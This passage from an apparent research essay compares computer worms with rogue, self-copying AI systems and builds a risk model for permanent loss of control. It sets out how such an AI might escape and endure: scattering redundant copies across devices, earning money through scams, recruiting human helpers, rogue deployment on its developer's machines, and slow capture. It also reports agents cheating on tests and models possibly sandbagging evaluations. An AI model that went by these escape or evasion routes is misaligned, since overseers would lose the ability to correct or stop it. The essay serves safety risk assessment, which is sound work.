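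Conficker's decay rate can be used to estimate how durable such a hiding place would be. Suppose the system needs all of its 100 pieces, each stored on a different device, and owners clean or discard 37% of the devices a year. The chance that all 100 pieces survive even one month is only about 2%. But if the system stores each piece on ten devices, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives a full year is about 99.5%. That would take only 1,000 devices, which is tiny for a botnet. The calculation assumes that losses are independent, so a defender who found the hiding method could make survival much less likely.

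If an intelligent program went quiet, a count of its running copies could be misleading, a problem defenders rarely had with worms. No AI system is known to have done anything like this, and current small models make mistakes in much simpler tasks, so the scenario is weak evidence about present systems.

### Money and human help

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the best-known analysis of rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The Palisade paper credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

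METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. It estimated that agents which captured 5% of the market for business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $1 to $2 per chip per hour, every $100 million would rent roughly 6,000 to 11,000 data-centre chips for a year. METR also thought the authorities would struggle to shut such a population down, because the agents could spread across many small groups of machines. The experts it consulted thought that competent use of known anonymity methods would probably hide most of these groups.

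This was an untested argument about what capable agents could do. In 2025, UK AISI tested some of the steps. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity checks that banks use, so UK AISI expected them to have serious trouble without human helpers. Newer models may do better, and one helper with a valid passport might be enough to get past those checks.

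The history of botnets partly supports METR's view of shutdown. Emotet's operators kept their servers out of police reach for almost seven years, and GameOver Zeus's operators did so for nearly three, but police eventually reached both sets of servers.

A copy that pays for its server is unlike any infection, because no owner needs to clean the machine, no patch would help, and the hosting company sees an ordinary customer. To remove it, somebody has to identify the account and persuade the company to close it. But the company will also switch the copy off if it stops earning the dollar or two an hour that the server costs, whereas Conficker ran for years on machines whose owners paid for the electricity. The ability to earn money therefore makes both spread and survival more likely, but only for systems that are good enough at earning it, and the record of worms can't be used to estimate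 how often that would be the case.

### Stored weights and running copies

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

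The attempt to recall LLaMA's leaked weights failed completely. The outcome is less alarming than it sounds, because a stored file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto a suitable chip, starts it and connects it to software that can act. No copy of LLaMA is known to have spread by itself. People copied the files because they wanted them, so the leak is evidence about sharing between people and provides little evidence about self-propagating software.

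Even if defenders stopped every running copy of an AI-driven worm, someone who had kept the file could start a new outbreak, as happened with Mirai's source code. In Dowdle's terms, stopping every running copy would be closer to elimination than to eradication, because defenders could never safely stop watching for new outbreaks.

Old weights also become somewhat less dangerous over time, because defenders fix the flaws that the model knows how to exploit and get better models of their own. But age affects weights less than a worm, since whoever holds them can train them further or give the model information about newer flaws. For published weights, the chance of deleting every stored copy is close to zero. The chance of stopping every running copy has to be estimated separately, and it could be high for a model that needs rare hardware.

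### Drastic measures

Some writers on AI discuss measures on the scale of switching off the world's electricity, which nobody ever considered for getting rid of a worm. If such measures worked, the history of worms would make AI look harder to stop than it is.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, examined three options that might be available at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an immediate catastrophic threat:

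- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground would damage electronics over a wide area.
- **A global internet shutdown.** This would stop copies from communicating and from reaching new machines.
- **Specialised AI tools.** Defenders would release programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer thinks completely shutting down the internet would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher answers that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system, but he accepts that copies would probably keep spreading.

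Gruetzemacher's own plan has three levels of response. The lowest covers measures up to isolating a single data centre. The next includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, and the highest extends to power stations and factories. The damage each response causes should be roughly proportional to the damage from the incident. Measures against a hostile system should stay in place until defenders have removed the threat.

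Under his rule of proportion, a government might cut off a cloud region during an attack, but it would not do so to remove a few thousand quiet copies. Drastic measures could therefore help with neutralisation but leave the slow final stage of a clean-up much as it was for Conficker. They could even lengthen it. In 1988, sites that cut off their mail to stop the Morris worm also cut themselves off from the fixes.

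Gruetzemacher puts more hope in preparation. For example, power stations could have shutdown controls that work only by hand, and robots could require regular authorisation from hardware under human control. The aim is to make regaining control possible, though extremely costly, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Such measures would limit what the copies could do without reducing their number.

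### Defensive AI agents

In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests another response to the worm that Guan and colleagues built. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents, and writes that people may need to release AI agents of their own onto it to act as "white blood cells".

One argument for using software agents in defence is that they could work as fast as the attack, which people can't. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow by 26% a day, and defenders would have to remove copies faster than that to make the number fall. The FBI's operation against PlugX cleaned about 33 computers or networks a day.

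Unlike white blood cells, which patrol one body, agents released onto the internet would enter machines belonging to millions of owners, most of whom have not agreed to let them in. Welchia also entered machines without permission, and its searching overloaded networks. A cleverer agent might search more carefully, but it would still need to be able to break into machines, and a defender who lost control of it would have created a second problem of the same kind. Gruetzemacher raises this concern about Vermeer's "hunter/killer" AI, which would probably have to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting. He also thinks such tools would be more useful for removing copies after containment than for stopping an attack, because they can't quickly cut off a rogue system's power or computing.

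The better version of Clark's idea is an agent that patrols its owner's network with permission. Such an agent would raise *r* and lower *b* on well-run networks at little risk to anyone else. It would not reach the neglected machines on which Conficker survived unless internet providers or manufacturers got their customers' consent in advance.

### Which way the differences point

The table shows how each difference changes the chances, compared with a typical worm. Eradication here means stopping every running copy.

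| Difference from worms | Spread | Neutralisation | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large files and scarce chips | Less likely | More likely | More likely |
| Visible traffic | Less likely | More likely if somebody is monitoring | Little change |
| Dependence on a provider (hosted models only) | Much less likely | Much more likely | Much more likely |
| Stronger motives to clean up | Slightly less likely | More likely | Slightly more likely |
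| Finding new ways in | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Responding to defenders | More likely | Much less likely | Much less likely |
| Earning money and winning human help | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Published weights | More likely | Little change for one outbreak | Little change, but new outbreaks can follow |

The rows are judgements, and they shouldn't simply cancel out, because they apply at different stages. If an AI system is already running on 10,000 machines, its size and traffic have evidently not stopped it from spreading, and it has probably shown that it can find new ways into machines. Evidence that made the spread seem unlikely beforehand should then count for much less when forecasting the clean-up.

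The rates from worms therefore probably overstate how likely today's AI systems are to spread widely. If a system did spread widely, defenders would probably fail to neutralise it more often than the 20% of the time they failed with well-known programs. The ten-year estimate for removing 99% of copies could be too long or too short. Owners of expensive chips would remove copies faster than owners of old PCs, but a copy on a rented server has no such owner.

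The balance is also likely to shift. Small models are improving and cheap hardware is getting faster, which weakens the points in the first three rows. More capable models would also be better at finding new ways in, responding to defenders and earning money. The motive to clean up is the only factor with no obvious reason to decline.

### An AI that never leaves its owner's machines

The largest gap in the comparison is that an AI system could get beyond human control without copying itself. It could stay where its owner put it, and people might be unable to stop it or might decide not to. Worms provide evidence only about copies on other people's computers.

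One way this could happen is a rogue deployment, in which an AI agent runs on its developer's own machines without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI models could already start one. It suggests that an agent might do so because developers train agents to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways". An agent in a rogue deployment would not need to break into strangers' machines, find a suitable chip or move its weights past a firewall, so most of the obstacles in the table would not apply.

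Gruetzemacher describes a slower route he calls "slow capture". Over several years, companies and governments hand more of their work to AI systems, staff lose the skills to do it themselves, and oversight weakens. People then keep the systems running because switching them off would stop payments, hospitals or food deliveries. The systems don't break in or hide, and everyone may know where the machines are.

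*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent from open environments with no central authority. The open environments resemble a worm outbreak, because the controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agents. But slow capture could happen where one organisation governs every agent and can reach every copy. The obstacle would be the losses from stopping the agents, or a failure to agree that stopping them was necessary.

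An organisation that depends on an AI system might leave it running for decades even if there were only one copy to remove, and neither *b* nor *r* describes this. OpenAI stopped its escaped training agent in two and a half hours, but no customers depended on that agent. A better reference class for slow capture would be systems that organisations kept using after learning of serious faults, because replacing them cost too much.

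## Putting the estimate into a risk model and checking it

Worms provide evidence only about what happens after a program has spread. To estimate the chance of permanently losing control of a self-copying AI, a risk model combines the rates from worms with evidence about the other parts of the problem. The worked example below gives a chance of 0.25% over five years, but changing only the definition of "permanent" raises it to 3.3%.

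### Splitting one event into steps

Engineers who study rare accidents use probabilistic risk assessment. They split an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. That study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

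For a chain of four steps, the calculation is:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose one reactor in 1,000 loses coolant each year and the emergency pumps fail in one of every 100 such losses. The chance of both is then one in 100,000 per reactor each year. But the pump failure rate has to come from coolant losses, not routine tests, because an earthquake that breaks a pipe may break the pumps too.

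### Two adaptations to AI

Traditional risk assessment relies on parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a modern AI model can't easily be split into such parts, and that an AI system might fail in ways its designers never considered. They aim to cover many risks roughly, so they ask assessors for coarse bands, such as an order of magnitude (1% to 10%, for example), instead of precise probabilities. Assessors base each band on test results, experience with comparable systems and theoretical arguments, and record the evidence and assumptions behind it.

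*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) examines fewer scenarios in more detail. It calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to the end, and the harm that results. It first estimates these numbers for the case where no AI is involved, relying heavily on historical rates. Experts then judge how the numbers would change if an AI model could pass particular tests. Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss and revise their answers before the answers are combined.

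One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as substitute experts. To test their human review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the result comes from only one person.

Their detailed testing covers people who use AI for cyberattacks. For loss of control, they acknowledge that there is no baseline without AI. Worm data can partly fill this gap, since people lost control of worms without any AI involved.

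Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this kind of calculation fails completely for loss of control because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of AI systems' inclinations are immature. They prefer to examine who is responsible for each safeguard and whether that person would learn of a problem in time. Their objection is strongest for a gradual loss of control, which may have no identifiable first event. A chain of steps is easier to justify for a self-copying program, because there is a first event and there are records of what defenders did next.

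### The four-step chain

The event to estimate is that, within the next five years, a self-copying AI system escapes and nobody ever neutralises it. It has four steps:

1. A copy of an AI system runs outside its owner's control.
2. The copies sustain their numbers, each producing at least one successor on average, until they occupy 10,000 machines.
3. Defenders fail to neutralise them within a year of the first copy.
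4. The loss is permanent.

Worms provide almost no evidence about step 1, which depends on laboratory tests, incident reports, developers' security and how many people would release such a system on purpose. For step 2, worms show how to calculate with *b* and *r*, but the values have to come from data on AI systems.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and recommended calling these rates observed frequencies instead of probabilities. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests, for example, is an observed frequency on machines that researchers had prepared, not the probability of step 1 or step 2. Multiplying test scores doesn't produce a probability either. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies average scores for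 harmful motive, capability and evasion of monitoring. The product could help rank models, but a product of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of losing control.

Worm data helps most with step 3, but the 21% failure rate calculated earlier has no time limit. Of the 14 programs with a clear answer, six disabled themselves or were neutralised by defenders within a year of release: the Xerox worm, Morris, Welchia, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Another seven were still a problem after about a year: Stuxnet, GameOver Zeus, Emotet, Mirai, Mozi, the PlugX worm and Shai-Hulud. BADBOX 2.0 is excluded because observation stopped after ten months. The failure rate with a one-year limit is therefore 7 in 13, or 54%, with a Jeffreys interval of 28% to 78%.

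Much of that increase reflects how long defenders took to pay attention. For instance, nobody seized Emotet's servers in its first year. An AI outbreak would probably attract attention sooner, but it could also respond to what defenders did. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so 50% seems a reasonable middle value.

There is little worm data for step 4. Of the seven programs that lasted more than a year, five were later neutralised. Mirai's descendants were still active after almost ten years, and Shai-Hulud is too recent to judge. No record can show that a loss of control is permanent, only that it has lasted so far.

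### A worked example

All the values below are illustrative, and only those for step 3 are based on counted cases.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A copy runs outside its owner's control | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2. The copies sustain their numbers | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 3. Defenders fail for a year | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 4. The loss is permanent | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.0004% | 0.25% | 18% |

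The middle column gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or one chance in 400. The high result is 45,000 times the low one.

Multiplying all the low values together exaggerates the uncertainty. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of being too high, the chance that all were too high would be one in 160,000. Murray and colleagues instead draw a random value for each step from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to produce a distribution of results.

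Even so, the table shows where better evidence would help. The high value is 50 times the low value for step 4, 25 times for step 2, nine times for step 1 and only four times for step 3. More research on old worms would therefore narrow the total less than research on any other step. Testing whether AI copies can sustain their numbers against defended networks would be more useful, and no published experiment has done this.

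The chain also leaves out the slow capture that Gruetzemacher describes, in which people come to depend on AI systems that never copy themselves, so the 0.25% is not an estimate of all loss of control. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) deals with omissions by adding a catch-all probability to its own chain. But multiplying by another probability can't raise the result, so the catch-all can account for a forgotten obstacle but not for a forgotten route to the same harm. Modellers normally allow for forgotten routes with a separate "leak" term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity.

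### If any surviving copy counts

Suppose that somebody changes the last step to "any copy survives", meaning that at least one copy is still running five years later. Step 3 then drops out, because copies can keep running after defenders have neutralised a program, as Conficker's did. About 65% of well-known programs had a copy running after five years. With the middle values for the first two steps, the result is:

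0.5 × 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.0325, or 3.3%

This is 13 times the original answer, although nothing about AI or its defenders has changed. If stored files also counted as copies, the answer for any popular model with published weights would be close to 100% today. A headline writer could describe all three figures as the chance that an AI "escapes for good".

### When one cause affects several steps

Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A risk model with four steps has six pairs of steps that could be related, and one with ten steps has 45. An AI that is good at breaking into machines is probably also good at avoiding detection, so a single cause can raise several probabilities together.

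Imagine that there is a 25% chance that AI systems turn out to be weak at all of this, a 50% chance that they are middling, and a 25% chance that they are strong. The low, middle and high columns of the table describe those three cases. There are two ways to combine them:

- **Average each step, then multiply.** The averages are 50%, 18%, 50% and 18%, which give about 0.8%.
- **Multiply within each case, then average.** The weak case adds almost nothing, the middling case adds 0.5 × 0.25% = 0.125%, and the strong case adds 0.25 × 18% = 4.5%. The total is 4.6%.

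The second answer is almost six times the first, and it is the correct one if a single cause drives all four steps. The first method doesn't update the probability of later steps when earlier ones succeed. If copies had spread to 10,000 machines and resisted defenders for a year, there would be an 88% chance that we were in the strong case, so the probability for step 4 should be 45%, not 18%.

Steps can also be negatively correlated. If programs that spread aggressively tend to be short-lived, as NotPetya was, treating the steps as independent makes the total too high.

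Murray and colleagues also warn that if tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding more steps to the risk model would not correct this, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

### Updating a step after a new case

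If an AI-driven worm spread to 10,000 machines next year and defenders neutralised it within three months, that result would update the beta distribution used for the base rates. For step 3, the distribution starts as Beta(7.5, 6.5), based on seven failures and six successes, with a mean of 54%. One more success would make it Beta(7.5, 7.5) and lower the mean to 50%.

That treats the first real AI outbreak as no more informative than the Morris worm, which is hard to justify. An analyst might instead count each old case as a quarter of an AI case. The starting distribution is then Beta(2.25, 2), with a mean of 53%, and the new success makes it Beta(2.25, 3), with a mean of 43%. The quarter is a judgement, so the analyst should choose it before knowing how the outbreak ends. If the worm were still spreading after three months, it would be too early to count the case as a failure.

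The same outbreak would also show that steps 1 and 2 can happen. If the analyst therefore raised both to their high values, the total would become 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.1, or 1.9%. That would be almost eight times the earlier estimate, even though the defenders had won.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can't test an estimate like this against outcomes, because the event has never happened. These five questions can still expose a bad one:

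1. **Did the analyst define the event before counting cases?** Someone who counts first can choose between 0.25% and 3.3% afterwards.
2. **Does every rate have a named denominator?** "Seven of 13 well-known programs" is much harder to misuse than "54% of worms".
3. **Are unfinished cases still in the data, and marked as unfinished?** Dropping them or guessing how they ended can bias the rate in either direction.
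4. **Does each correction have its own argument and size?** The failure rate for step 3 rose from 21% to 54% because of a time limit, which has nothing to do with AI. If the analyst had merged that change with an adjustment for AI's ability to adapt, nobody could dispute one without the other.
5. **Does a second method or reference class give a similar answer?** If not, the analyst should explain the difference.

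Halstead and Righetti built a risk model from attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the likely damage. Because the model might be wrong, they also asked survey respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, which is a good way to check it. The answers broadly agreed on the order of magnitude, but respondents disagreed strongly about some of the inputs, including how willing states would be to release such worms. Their agreement on the overall risk is therefore weak evidence that anyone estimated the inputs correctly.

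### Comparing worms with invasive species

Attempts to eradicate invasive species are a useful second reference class because the target reproduces, people often notice it late, and a few survivors can restore the population. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compiled 1,550 attempts to remove animals such as rats, goats and cats from 998 islands. They report that 1,081 of 1,227 attempts (88%) succeeded.

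The denominator leaves out attempts that were unfinished, planned or unconfirmed, and 167 in which people removed the species but it later came back. Those 167 should count as failures if the question is whether the species stayed away, which lowers the rate to 1,081 in 1,394, or 78%. Leaving them out makes sense only for judging whether a removal method works. Emotet raises the same problem, since police removed it and its operators rebuilt it. Spatz and colleagues note that people under-report failures, so the true rates may be lower.

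Eradication is easier on islands because water slows reinvasion and people can treat the whole area. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) covers 173 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, mostly on mainlands, and only 51% of them succeeded. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted campaigns still under way at the end of 2009 as failures. Campaigns were more likely to succeed if they began within four years of someone noticing the problem and before the species had spread widely.

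A company network that administrators can disconnect is somewhat like an island, but the open internet is more like a mainland. In both studies, people had also chosen to attempt eradication, presumably often because they thought it was feasible, whereas few people tried to remove every copy of Conficker. The 88% is therefore too optimistic for a program that has already spread across the internet, and the comparison is no reason to lower the 65% chance that some copy survives for five years.

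It is less informative about step 3, because defenders can neutralise a program without eradicating it. Conservationists make a similar distinction. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, a study of invasive plants, notes that eradicating large, established populations is often unrealistic, but control can still stop them spreading and help native plants recover.
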